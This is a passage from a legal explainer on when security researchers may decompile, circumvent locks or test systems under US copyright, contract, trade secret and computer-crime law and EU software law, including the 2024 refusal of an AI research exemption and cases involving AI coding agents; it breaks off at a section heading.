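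Section 1201(g) covers encryption research, which means identifying flaws in the encryption applied to copyrighted works in order to advance knowledge of encryption or help develop encryption products. The researcher must have obtained the encrypted copy lawfully and made a good-faith effort to get permission before the circumvention. The circumvention must be necessary for the research and must not infringe copyright or break any other applicable law. Courts also consider how the researcher shared the findings, whether she has suitable training, experience or employment in the field, and whether she told the copyright owner what she found.

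If the router's encryption is sound and the flaw is in the login page behind it, a researcher who decrypts the firmware to reach that page is probably not doing encryption research, since she has no interest in the encryption itself. Asking the vendor for permission is also awkward, because it warns the vendor before she has found anything. The statute requires only a good-faith effort to get permission, so a refusal doesn't by itself disqualify her, but it does leave a written record that the vendor said no. Training is also a factor, and a self-taught hobbyist would do worse on it than a professor.

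Section 1201(j) allows security testing, meaning access to a computer, system or network solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, with the authorisation of its owner or operator. The testing must not infringe copyright or break any other applicable law. Courts also consider whether the tester used the findings solely to promote the security of that owner or operator, or shared them directly with the developer, and whether she handled them in a way that doesn't help infringers or intruders.

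The exception fits a consultant whom a bank hires to test its network. An independent researcher who owns a router can presumably authorise herself to test it, but she has no such authority over a leased cable box, a hospital's scanner or the part of an alarm system that runs on the provider's servers. It's also unclear whether decrypting a firmware file on a laptop counts as "accessing a computer" in the sense Congress intended. The researcher wants her findings to protect everyone who owns that model, perhaps through a conference talk, but the statute favours using them to protect one owner or reporting them directly to the developer. In a 2017 study of section 1201, the Copyright Office recommended that Congress broaden this exception.

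### The temporary exemption for security research

Independent researchers rely instead on a regulation that exempts particular classes of works from the ban on circumvention. The Librarian of Congress can grant these exemptions every three years, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Under the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024), the evidence must show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses of a class of works during the next three years. The Register also considers factors such as the effect on research and on the market for the works.

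The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention* contains the resulting rules, which lift the ban for users of each listed class. The security research class covers computer programs of any kind. Some of its wording comes from section 1201(j), but the two texts differ in several places.

| Condition | Section 1201(j) | Security research exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The owner or operator of the computer authorises the testing | The device is lawfully acquired, or the owner or operator of the system authorises the work |
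| Purpose | Solely good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a flaw | The same |
| Setting | No separate condition | An environment designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public |
| Findings | Courts ask whether they served solely the owner's or operator's security, or went directly to the developer | Used primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of devices or their users, and not in a way that facilitates infringement |
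| Other laws | Breaking one forfeits the exception | Breaking one doesn't forfeit the exemption, but the researcher remains liable under that law |
| Duration | Permanent | Three years at a time |

For the researcher with the router, the change in the first row matters most. Because she bought the device lawfully, she needs nobody's authorisation to break its encryption for research. The condition on findings also suits her better. The word "primarily" allows her to use them in a paper or a talk, provided that their main use is to make such devices safer, and the text does not require her to report to the manufacturer first.

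The safe-environment requirement excludes some reckless testing. Someone who attacks a car's brakes on a public road could lose the exemption. The same test should qualify on a closed track, and it qualifies most clearly on a bench with no outside connection.

The exemption covers circumvention "on" a lawfully acquired device on which the program operates, which leaves it unclear whether the lock can be broken on a different machine. Suppose a researcher copies a router's encrypted firmware to her laptop and decrypts it there. The program normally operates on the router, but she breaks the lock on the laptop. If she runs the firmware in an emulator, the laptop fits the wording better because the program then operates there too. It would be strange for the exemption to depend on the emulator, since the research is the same, but the text doesn't rule out that argument.

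Services that run only on a vendor's servers fall under the second route, so the researcher needs the operator's authorisation. The exemption ends with a warning that qualifying research may still create liability under other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute. Until 2021, researchers who violated any other applicable law lost the exemption altogether, so a minor breach of another law could expose them to a circumvention claim. The Librarian then replaced that condition with the current warning.

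The exemption covers only the act of circumvention. Other parts of section 1201 ban supplying tools and services for breaking locks, and the Librarian cannot make exceptions to those bans, as the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021) explains.

### The First Amendment challenge

Some researchers object to needing an exemption at all. In 2016 Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware engineer, sued the government with EFF's help. They argued that section 1201 violates the First Amendment because it stops people from accessing works they have a right to discuss, study and quote. They also argued that the exemption process, held every three years, works like a licensing system for speech.

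The plaintiffs lost in *Green v. Department of Justice*. The D.C. Circuit refused a preliminary injunction in 2022 and rejected the broad challenge in 2024. To get the whole ban struck down, the plaintiffs had to show that its unconstitutional applications were substantial compared with its legitimate ones, and the court held that they hadn't. It also rejected the argument that the rulemaking amounts to censorship in advance. If the government prosecutes a researcher, she could still argue that the law is unconstitutional as applied to her work, but that is a much riskier way to establish the right.

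### The 2024 refusal to exempt AI research

In the 2024 round, petitioners asked for a new exemption for what IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) calls "trustworthiness" research on AI systems. They wanted to test generative AI models for problems such as bias and harmful output, which aren't necessarily security flaws and so may fall outside the existing exemption. The request didn't concern using AI models to study other devices, such as routers.

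The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian followed her advice. Her main reason was that the statute allows an exemption only if the ban on circumvention is what hinders the lawful use. The researchers mostly complained that AI companies could suspend their accounts or enforce terms of service, and an exemption from section 1201 would not have prevented either.

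She also doubted that many of the methods break a lock at all. A researcher may word a prompt to get an answer that a chatbot would normally refuse to give, but entering text through the ordinary interface doesn't necessarily bypass a control on access to the model's code. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed this part of the decision and reported that the Office had accepted the Hacking Policy Council's request to clarify that common AI research techniques don't violate section 1201. The Council had lobbied for the exemption, so it had a reason to read the decision favorably. Still, an official statement that an activity needs no exemption is useful to a defendant, even though courts don't have to follow it.

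The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) says that refusing an exemption is not a judgement on the merits of the activity. It adds that petitioners can return with more evidence in the next round, and that Congress could address the underlying policy concerns by creating permanent exemptions. The Office also called section 1201 "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies", as Ritti reported in *US Copyright Office adds three classes of temporary exemptions* (2024).

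The refusal didn't affect the existing security research exemption, which the Librarian renewed in the same round. That exemption applies to "computer programs", which should include an AI system's software if the research concerns a security flaw. It doesn't specify which tools a researcher may use, so using a language model to read decompiled code doesn't by itself disqualify her.

Companies can fill part of the gap by giving permission, because bypassing a control with the copyright owner's authority isn't circumvention. In January 2026 the bug bounty company HackerOne introduced a framework for good-faith AI research that also covers safety problems and unexpected behaviour (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). The framework is voluntary, so it helps only with companies that adopt it.

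### The 2027 round

The current exemptions last until October 2027, and the process for replacing them has begun. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), the notice that opened the round in June, describes a streamlined procedure for renewing an exemption exactly as written. A petitioner briefly explains why people still need the exemption and declares that, as far as she knows, the facts and law behind it haven't materially changed. Opponents can block this route only with evidence that a new development, such as a court decision, a technology or a business model, makes the old record unreliable. Anyone who wants different wording has to file a separate petition and prove the case from the beginning.

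The U.S. Copyright Office received 43 renewal petitions. On 28 October 2026 it announced that the Register intends to recommend readopting all but one of the existing exemptions (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The security research exemption is among those due for renewal (Gayed, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, 2026).

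The exception is medical device repair, an exemption the D.C. Circuit had upheld eight weeks earlier. Manufacturers submitted sworn statements that their servicing software and manuals are separate works from the software that runs the device, with separate locks and licences. The Office found that these statements might undermine the old record, so the exemption must now go through the full procedure. Security research on medical devices doesn't depend on this exemption, because the security exemption covers computer programs generally. The episode shows that an exemption can lose its automatic renewal within weeks of being upheld in court if a well-funded opponent brings new evidence.

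There were also 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions, compared with 11 in the previous round. The Office has grouped them, together with medical device repair, into ten classes. Gayed names classes on captioning, disc playback, video games, repair, and unlocking smart televisions to remove software that tracks what people watch. None of these is about AI research or security research, but his list is incomplete, so one of the others might be.

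The October notice does discuss AI elsewhere, in connection with an existing exemption that lets researchers at nonprofit institutions break locks to analyse large collections of texts or films by computer. Publishers raised concerns about AI training, and the Office replied that the exemption already permits these researchers, within its limits, to break locks to compile training data. The exemption concerns books and films, so it doesn't cover breaking locks on firmware to train a model.

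The first comments on the ten classes are due on 7 December 2026, opposition comments on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. Hearings will follow in the spring. If the Librarian accepts the Register's recommendation, the security research exemption will keep its current wording until October 2030. That wording dates from 2021, before AI agents could decompile and test a program on their own.

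## Can contracts, trade secrets and US computer-crime law forbid what copyright allows?

Fair use is a defence to copyright claims, and the security research exemption covers circumvention claims. A vendor can still sue under other laws for breach of contract, trade secret misappropriation or unauthorised access to its servers. For a researcher who bought a router, the licence is the most likely problem, since she probably had to accept one before the device would work. Trade secret law mostly favours her, and computer-crime law hardly matters until her work reaches someone else's machine.

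### Licence terms against reverse engineering

The leading case is *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003). Harold Bowers sold an add-on for computer-aided design software, and the licence in the package prohibited reverse engineering. Baystate, a competitor, reverse engineered the product anyway and released a similar one. A jury awarded Bowers about $3.8 million for breach of contract, and the Federal Circuit upheld the award.

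Baystate had argued that federal copyright law overrides (preempts) such terms. Contract law is state law, and the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. The majority replied that contract rights are not equivalent, because a contract binds only the people who agree to it, whereas copyright binds everyone. A buyer could therefore be bound by a promise not to reverse engineer a product, even if copyright law would treat doing so as fair use.

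Judge Timothy Dyk dissented on this point. He accepted that two companies can negotiate such a promise, but Bowers's buyers had no chance to negotiate. He reasoned that a take-it-or-leave-it ban on every copy of a program works much like a law that abolishes fair use for that program. A state couldn't pass such a law, so he thought its courts shouldn't enforce the equivalent licence. He relied on *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), in which the Fifth Circuit refused to apply a Louisiana statute that let software sellers ban decompilation in their licences.

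The Eighth Circuit sided with the *Bowers* majority in *Davidson v. Jung* (2005). Players of Blizzard's games met online through the company's service, Battle.net. A group of volunteers, frustrated by its crashes and cheats, reverse engineered the games and wrote a substitute server called bnetd. They had clicked "I agree" to terms that forbade reverse engineering, and the court held that they had given up whatever right to do it copyright law allowed them. The court also held that the interoperability exception in section 1201 did not apply, partly because people with pirated games could play on bnetd.

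In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2017), the Fourth Circuit upheld a verdict against a British company that had studied SAS's statistics software to build a compatible product. The software's licence prohibited reverse engineering. A North Carolina law on unfair trade practices tripled the damages from about $26 million to $79 million. European law voids some such prohibitions, so the same conduct can have a different outcome there.

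The Supreme Court has never decided whether copyright law preempts a contractual ban on reverse engineering, and some recent decisions favour Dyk's side of the argument. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit threw out a contract claim over copied song lyrics because the promise amounted to a promise not to copy. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, which had collected public posts from the site. He reasoned that X was trying to use its terms to create a private copyright system. A researcher could cite both cases, but neither involved software, and a vendor would answer that its clause forbids analysis, not just copying. In most of the country, a researcher should assume that a clause she accepted is enforceable.

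The researcher may not have accepted the contract, though. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), the Second Circuit refused to enforce terms that users could see only by scrolling past the download button. Someone who buys a used router that is already set up, or downloads its firmware from a public support page, may never have agreed to any terms.

The people Bowers, Blizzard and SAS sued had built substitutes for their products. A researcher who publishes a flaw takes no sales from the vendor in that way, so the vendor would find it harder to prove a loss. It could still ask a court to order her to stop, or it could close the account her device needs to function. The cost of a legal defence may be enough to deter her, which would help explain why the researchers Pisaniello and colleagues interviewed named contract law more often than any other risk.

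### Why reverse engineering isn't theft of a secret

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in federal court when someone takes a trade secret by "improper means". Under the Act, these include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, but not reverse engineering or independent derivation.

The exclusion follows from how trade secrets relate to patents. An inventor can stop everyone else from using an invention by patenting it, but has to publish it, and the protection generally lasts 20 years from the application. A trade secret can last forever and requires no publication. If it also stopped buyers from examining what they had bought, few companies would have a reason to publish their inventions. The Supreme Court made a version of this argument in *Kewanee v. Bicron* (1974). It allowed states to protect trade secrets, partly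 because anyone remained free to work them out from the product.

A contract can take that freedom away. If the router's maker shows a consultant its protocol under a non-disclosure agreement, she owes the maker a duty of secrecy and would breach it by publishing the protocol. A licence clause against decompiling is a weaker basis for a trade secret claim, because a promise not to examine something isn't a promise to keep it secret. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal court in California dismissed a trade secret claim that rested on reverse engineering in breach of a licence, though the vendor still had its contract claim. Many licences now add that the software contains trade secrets and that the user will keep them confidential. This gives vendors a better argument, although it is odd to call something secret after selling it widely.

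A dispute over an iPhone flaw shows that a duty of secrecy can restrict the publication of security research. On 18 June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published "usbliter8", an attack on start-up code that Apple builds permanently into two generations of its chips. Magnet Forensics, which sells phone-unlocking tools to police forces, sued on 7 July, alleging that a former contractor, Mario Del Gaudio, had worked on the same flaw for Magnet and that the publication drew on that work. Paradigm Shift says its research was independent. *Policy Pulse* (2026), the newsletter of disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection of researchers, reports that a federal judge in Georgia found Magnet likely to succeed on its trade secret and contract claims and ordered the defendants to take down the article and code by 23 July. Chawake (2026), in *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone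 hack offline*, also reports the order.

The secret in this case was a flaw in another company's product. According to Syzov (2026), a Ukrainian report on the lawsuit, Magnet complained that the publication had alerted Apple and made the flaw less valuable to customers. Researchers normally report a flaw in order to alert the manufacturer. A stranger who found the same weakness in a purchased phone would have had a complete defence to a trade secret claim, but someone who has worked for an exploit seller may have to prove where the idea came from.

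The order came five weeks after publication, which may have been too late to preserve the secret. *A Helpful Reminder of Utilizing a TRO* (Greenberg and Burr, 2024) points out that information typically loses its protection once it has spread widely, even if someone released it unlawfully. Companies therefore have a reason to ask for emergency orders before a researcher publishes, when a court has had little time to examine the facts.

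### Does cheap decompilation end the secrecy?

To qualify as a trade secret, information must have economic value because other people don't know it and couldn't "readily ascertain" it by proper means. Reverse engineering is a proper means. So if an AI agent can extract a protocol from a binary in half an hour, the protocol may no longer be a trade secret.

Courts deciding whether information is a trade secret have usually looked at how much effort it takes to obtain. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, contrasts products that anyone can copy as soon as they are on sale with those for which reverse engineering is "lengthy and expensive". A court in Illinois used similar reasoning in 2024 about customer spreadsheets that a former employee had allegedly taken. According to Chicago IP Litigation's *Taking Customer List Spreadsheet Constituted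 Likely Trade Secret Misappropriation* (2024), the spreadsheets deserved protection because the company had put considerable work into them and competitors couldn't easily reproduce them. The case involved no reverse engineering, but a vendor whose secrets are in software it ships would struggle to make the same argument if a competitor could reverse engineer the software in days instead of months. TrustedSec reported roughly that reduction in time for security products.

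Vendors can fairly reply that AI agents are cheap but still unreliable, as the BinaryAudit tests showed, so a competitor would need an expert to check what an agent extracted. Encryption also helps vendors. The Act excludes reverse engineering "or any other lawful means" from "improper means", and the word "other" suggests that the reverse engineering must be lawful too. A competitor who violated section 1201 by breaking encryption to reach the code might therefore lose the exclusion.

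Vendors could also cite *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which the defendants used a program to collect millions of life insurance quotes from a public website. The Eleventh Circuit held that this could be improper even though each quote was public, because a robot can collect far more than any person could. A vendor might make the same argument about an AI agent that reads a whole operating system overnight. The comparison is weak, since Compulife's database was on its own server and Congress expressly protected reverse engineering of products. But the case shows that judges may treat automated extraction differently from the same work done by hand.

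No appellate court appears to have decided how AI changes the test for whether information is readily ascertainable. The answer matters beyond reverse engineering, because readily ascertainable information has no trade secret protection against anyone, even an employee who leaves with a copy of it. Judges may therefore hesitate to rule that AI makes information readily ascertainable. Protocols and file formats in unprotected binaries are most at risk of losing protection, while code that runs only on the vendor's servers is least at risk.

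### The anti-hacking statute and its gates

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986, applies to work on those servers because it covers practically any device connected to the internet. Its broadest offence is intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or exceeding authorised access, and thereby obtaining information. The maximum sentence for a first offence of this kind is one year in prison, or five if, for example, the offender acted for financial gain.

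The Supreme Court narrowed the second half of the offence in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held by six votes to three that this didn't exceed his authorised access. It described the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a particular area within it. If they can, a bad motive for entering doesn't make the entry a federal hacking crime.

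A password is clearly a gate. ComplexDiscovery's *A program not yet publicly operational* (2026) notes that the Court left open, in a footnote, whether limits in a contract or policy also count. This matters to researchers because many websites let anyone in but have terms that ban security testing. Breaking those terms is at most a breach of contract if only technical barriers count, but could be a crime if written terms count too.

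In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit said that viewing pages open to the whole internet probably isn't access "without authorization" under the CFAA. hiQ, a data company, had collected information from public LinkedIn profiles. It succeeded on the CFAA issue, but the trial court later ruled that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy takes most of its definition of such research from the section 1201 exemption. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet doesn't qualify. *Policy Pulse* credits the change to years of discussion between prosecutors and hackers. It quotes Leonard Bailey, a department lawyer who worked on the policy, as saying the department was never interested in prosecuting such research.

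The policy is only guidance on how the department uses its discretion. Defendants can't enforce it in court, and a later administration could withdraw it. It doesn't bind private companies or state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime statutes.

Companies can sue under the CFAA if the access caused one of five kinds of harm. For most vendors the relevant harm is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, and ComplexDiscovery says vendors who sue on that basis can recover only economic damages. The cost of investigating an intrusion can count as a loss, so a few days of a security firm's time could be enough to meet the threshold, even if the researcher damaged nothing.

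### From your own vacuum to everyone else's

In February 2026 The Verge and other outlets reported on Sammy Azdoufal, who wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and wrote an app that connected with the security token from his own device. The servers accepted the token and gave him access to roughly 7,000 vacuums in other people's homes, including camera images and floor plans. He reported the flaw, and DJI fixed it.

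If US law applied to all of this, studying a vacuum he owned would raise questions of copyright and contract, but hardly any under the CFAA. Connecting to DJI's server with his own token was probably authorised too, at least for data about his own vacuum. Whether he was authorised to access the other 7,000 vacuums is a harder question.

If only technical barriers count as gates, Azdoufal had a good defence, because the server required a token and he supplied a valid one. DJI had failed to check which vacuums the token covered. A prosecutor could reply that any reasonable person would know that a stranger's living room is off limits, and that DJI's terms surely didn't permit him to look. Steering someone else's vacuum would be legally worse than reading its data, because other parts of the CFAA punish interfering with a computer.

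In a similar case, Andrew Auernheimer and a friend found in 2010 that AT&T's website would reveal an iPad owner's email address to anyone who entered the right serial number. They collected about 114,000 addresses, and Auernheimer was sentenced to 41 months in prison. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, so it did not decide whether collecting the addresses was a crime. Auernheimer had passed the addresses to a journalist, whereas the 2022 policy would favour someone who stops at the first sign of a problem and reports it.

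An AI agent makes this kind of accident more likely, since it can write a working client for a private server before its user understands what the server will send back. The user probably remains responsible. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, decided on 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit considered a web browser whose AI agent shops on Amazon for its users. It held that the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the website, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Ballard Spahr (2026) quotes the court as calling the agent "a tool, not a person". The decision rested partly on the fact that screen information passed through the user's own device. The court didn't decide whether the access was authorised, as ZwillGen points out, so the ruling doesn't settle the question about the 7,000 vacuums.

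### Permission to hack criminals

On 12 August 2026 President Trump ordered a programme under which private companies may break into other people's computers. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) covers two kinds of operation against foreign criminal groups. Surveillance operations secretly collect information and, by the memorandum's definition, involve access without the owner's authorisation. Effects operations disrupt or destroy systems or data.

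The conditions are strict. A company must pass vetting of its skills, staff and premises, and sign a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. Two directors, one from each department, must review every operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. They can't approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. If a company finds it has gone outside the approved limits, for example by hitting a system in the United States, it must stop and report it. The departments may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract.

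A presidential memorandum can't amend a statute, and this one requires the programme to comply with the CFAA. It seems to rely on the Act's exception for lawfully authorised law enforcement and intelligence work. According to ComplexDiscovery, no court has tested whether that exception extends to a private company working under government direction. The memorandum is also unclear about who does the hacking, because one passage describes operations by companies and another describes operations by the departments' own personnel.

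Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* (2026), a client note from a US law firm, concludes that the memorandum "purports to provide federal criminal immunity" but offers no apparent protection from civil suits. The note's reading on immunity is generous, since the memorandum never mentions immunity and any protection would have to come from the untested exception. The note seems right about civil suits, because criminals often route their attacks through hijacked computers. If a company disables a server that turns out to belong to a dental practice, the practice could sue under the CFAA or for negligence. The firm adds that a criminal trial might force a company to reveal its zero-days and methods in open court.

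The two departments had 60 days, until about 11 October, to write operating procedures. The memorandum doesn't require them to publish the procedures, and they don't appear to have done so. In *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that on 15 October the administration was still looking for people to lead the programme and hadn't settled how to pay or protect the companies. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble* (2026), Bailey, who worked on the 2022 charging policy, doubts that large companies will join while the risks are so poorly defined. Congress could settle the legal questions by statute, and a bill introduced in July would authorise much the same activity through letters of marque, the licences that governments once gave to privateers.

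The programme does not help independent researchers. It covers only operations against foreign criminal groups, so a researcher could not use it to test a vendor's server. If she wants permission in advance, she has to get it from the vendor, for instance through a bug bounty whose terms authorise the test. A participating company would have the government's written approval before it entered a stranger's computer, while a researcher who enters one by accident depends on prosecutors later accepting her account of her motives. Both could still be sued, but the company is more likely to have lawyers and insurance.

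## What may a researcher decompile in the European Union and the United Kingdom?

European law has no general fair use defence for software, so a researcher needs a specific exception before she decompiles anything, but a licence can't remove the most useful exceptions. In the United States, copyright law gives her a flexible defence, but contract law lets a vendor take much of it away.

The exceptions come from *Directive 2009/24/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), usually called the Software Directive. Most of its text dates from 1991. Each member state puts it into national law, and the Court of Justice of the European Union interprets it. Article 4 gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to copy a program, even temporarily, to translate or alter it, and to distribute it to the public. Decompiling involves copying and translating. As in the United States, copyright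 does not protect the ideas and principles behind a program.

| Provision | What a lawful user may do | Can a licence forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1) | Copy or alter the program where its intended use requires this, including to correct errors | It can set conditions, but under a 2021 ruling it can't ban error correction |
| Article 5(2) | Make a back-up copy needed for that use | No |
| Article 5(3) | Observe, study and test how the program functions while running it | No |
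| Article 6 | Decompile the parts needed to make another program work with it | No |

The last column follows mainly from Article 8, which makes contract terms "null and void" if they are contrary to Articles 5(2), 5(3) or 6. Article 8 doesn't mention Article 5(1), and that omission has caused problems in Britain.

### Testing a program from the outside

Article 5(3) is the easiest exception for a security researcher to use. Anyone with a right to use a copy of a program may observe, study or test how it functions to work out the ideas behind it, as long as she does so while loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing the program as she is entitled to. The researcher with the router, or an AI agent working for her, can send malformed requests to the router's login page, record its network traffic and note which inputs crash it.

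The leading case is the European part of SAS's dispute with World Programming, a British company, which the North Carolina litigation cost $79 million. World Programming had licensed a learning edition of SAS's statistics software and run scripts in it to check that its own product gave the same output. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2012) that copyright in a program doesn't cover its functionality, its programming language or the format of its data files. The court said that protecting these would let companies monopolise ideas. A researcher can therefore describe what a product does, including what it does wrong, without infringing the copyright in the program.

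SAS also argued that World Programming had used the program for purposes the licence did not allow. The English judge who referred the case to the Court of Justice thought that a licence could limit which acts a user performs, such as running or transmitting the program, but not the user's reasons for performing them. Otherwise any vendor could defeat Article 5(3) with standard terms. The Court of Justice broadly agreed, so a clause that lets a customer run a program but not test it should have no effect. In 2018 the English High Court refused to enforce the American judgment against World Programming, partly because doing so would undermine the policy against such clauses.

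The judges stressed that World Programming had never seen SAS's source code or decompiled its programs, which is an important limit on the ruling. Article 5(3) clearly covers giving `bmp_create` a negative height and watching the memory request fail. It's much less likely to cover finding the same flaw by reading the decompiled function, because decompiling means translating the code. Using a debugger falls somewhere in between, because it lets the researcher watch the program run but usually displays the instructions in disassembled form.

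### Decompiling to make programs work together

Article 6 expressly permits decompilation for the single purpose of obtaining information that an independently created program needs to work with other programs. The person decompiling must have a right to use a copy of the program, or be working for someone who does. Copying and translating the code must be indispensable for obtaining the information, and the information must not already be readily available. The person may decompile only the parts of the program necessary for this purpose.

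A person who decompiles a program may use the resulting information only for interoperability and may share it only where interoperability requires it. The limit on sharing could also affect someone who uploads code to an outside AI service. The person may not use the information to make a program that is substantially similar in its expression, and no one may apply the exception in a way that unreasonably harms the copyright owner's legitimate interests.

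These conditions suit a developer writing a free app to control the router, but not a bug hunter, who isn't making anything compatible and wants to look at whichever parts of the program seem vulnerable.

The developer could have a problem too if she finds a security flaw while working out the protocol. Read literally, Article 6 forbids her to use what she learned for any goal except interoperability, and warning other owners is a different goal. A vendor would embarrass itself by suing over a private report of its own mistake, but it might well object to a conference talk about it.

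### Is hunting for flaws a way of correcting errors?

That leaves Article 5(1), which became much more useful in October 2021. Selor, the Belgian government's recruitment agency, used an application that included software by Top System. Selor decompiled part of that software to disable a function that was causing problems. Top System sued, arguing that the law allowed decompilation only for interoperability.

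The Court of Justice disagreed. According to IPPT's *The lawful purchaser of a computer program may decompile that program* (2022), a lawful purchaser may decompile all or part of a program to correct errors that affect its operation, even if the correction is to switch off a function. She doesn't have to meet the conditions of Article 6, but she may decompile only as far as the correction requires and may not use the result for anything else. The law firm Wiggin notes that a contract can regulate how she corrects errors but can't ban her from correcting them. A vendor could, for example, reserve the right to make the repairs itself.

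The Court didn't say whether a vulnerability is an "error". It gave the word its ordinary meaning in computing, a defect that makes a program malfunction. According to Cuatrecasas' *Judgment confirming that the purchaser of software may decompile it*, the Court left the concept largely open.

A researcher could argue that a vulnerability is a defect even before anyone exploits it, because a router that allows unauthorised access isn't working as its buyer intended. A right to correct errors would also be of little use if it didn't include looking for them, since nobody can correct an error before finding it. The Directive's preamble says that a contract may not prohibit a lawful buyer from correcting errors, and it doesn't limit this to errors that have already caused damage.

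A vendor would answer that the exception covers only decompilation *necessary* for using the program as intended. Selor had a function that was already malfunctioning. Someone who decompiles a working router's firmware to look for flaws has no error to correct, only a suspicion that one exists, and the same suspicion could justify decompiling any program. Many bug hunters also don't correct the flaws they find. They report them and leave the vendor to write the fix, or they publish them, which the Court's restriction on using the results of decompilation seems to rule out.

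European courts are probably more likely to adopt the vendor's reading when a researcher is searching for flaws without a particular one in mind, because they interpret exceptions to copyright narrowly. The researcher's reading is stronger when an owner has a particular flaw in mind. A hospital that learns of an N-day in a scanner it owns, and can't get a fix from the manufacturer, could reasonably decompile the affected component to repair it. A freelance researcher who buys the same scanner to collect a bug bounty has a much weaker claim, even if her work protects more patients.

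Researchers who use AI for the analysis might instead rely on the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining. The directive defines this as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information, and having a model search a binary for flaws arguably fits. The exception covers computer programs, unlike the separate one for research organisations. But vendors can opt out by expressly reserving their rights, and it isn't clear that an exception for "reproductions and extractions" also covers translating the code. No court appears to have ruled on the point.

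### Changing values in a program's memory

The third ruling, *Sony v. Datel*, concerned cheating in a racing game. Euronews (2024) reports that Datel sold software that gave players unlimited boosts in *MotorStorm* on Sony's portable console and let them control the game with a motion sensor. The software changed variables the game had placed in the console's working memory, but not the game's code. Sony argued that this altered its program without permission.

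In October 2024 the Court of Justice held that the Directive does not protect the values a program stores temporarily while running. The Directive protects a program as its author expressed it in source code and object code (machine code), and those values are not part of that expression. Agence Europe's *Court of Justice interprets EU rules on legal protection of software* covers the ruling, which would be different if the stored values allowed someone to reproduce the program.

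This means a researcher can change a value in a program while it is running, for instance to see how it handles a negative height, without infringing the program's copyright. That doesn't excuse any decompiling she did beforehand to find where the value was stored. It can also be hard to distinguish variables from code. In July 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent a case about an ad blocker back to a lower court because the blocker might have altered protected code in the browser, not only data.

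### Locks and trade secrets

The EU has two sets of rules for locks on copyrighted works, while the United States has one. For films, music and most other works, a 2001 directive requires member states to prohibit both breaking a lock and supplying tools to do so. For computer programs, Article 7 of the Software Directive covers only tools. It applies to anyone who puts into circulation, or possesses for commercial purposes, something whose "sole intended purpose" is to help remove or bypass a program's protection without authorisation.

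The Directive therefore doesn't separately ban decrypting a router's firmware, though the copying this involves still needs an exception. Ghidra and general-purpose language models have many uses, so they don't meet the "sole intended purpose" test. A script that only unlocks one manufacturer's firmware might meet the test if its author publishes it.

Many products contain other copyrighted material besides software. In *Nintendo v. PC Box* (2014), the Court of Justice held that video games also include graphics and sound, which have their own copyright protection, so the stricter 2001 rules applied to the locks on Nintendo's consoles. A vendor could make a similar argument about a television or a car's entertainment system. The argument would be weaker for a router, because its encryption isn't there to protect the few icons it contains.

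The Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 is more permissive of reverse engineering than copyright law. Article 3 lists "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product as a lawful way to acquire a secret. The product must be publicly available or lawfully held by someone who has no valid duty to limit what she learns from it. Under the preamble, parties can agree otherwise by contract, but the law may limit their freedom to do so.

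A contract clause that forbids the testing allowed by Article 5(3) of the Software Directive is void, so it can't create a valid duty of secrecy. But a clause against decompiling to look for flaws isn't clearly void, and a vendor could try to rely on it. The Trade Secrets Directive's permission to disassemble a product doesn't extend to copyright, so a researcher who disassembles a binary may acquire the vendor's secrets lawfully and still infringe its copyright.

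### The Polish trains that would not start

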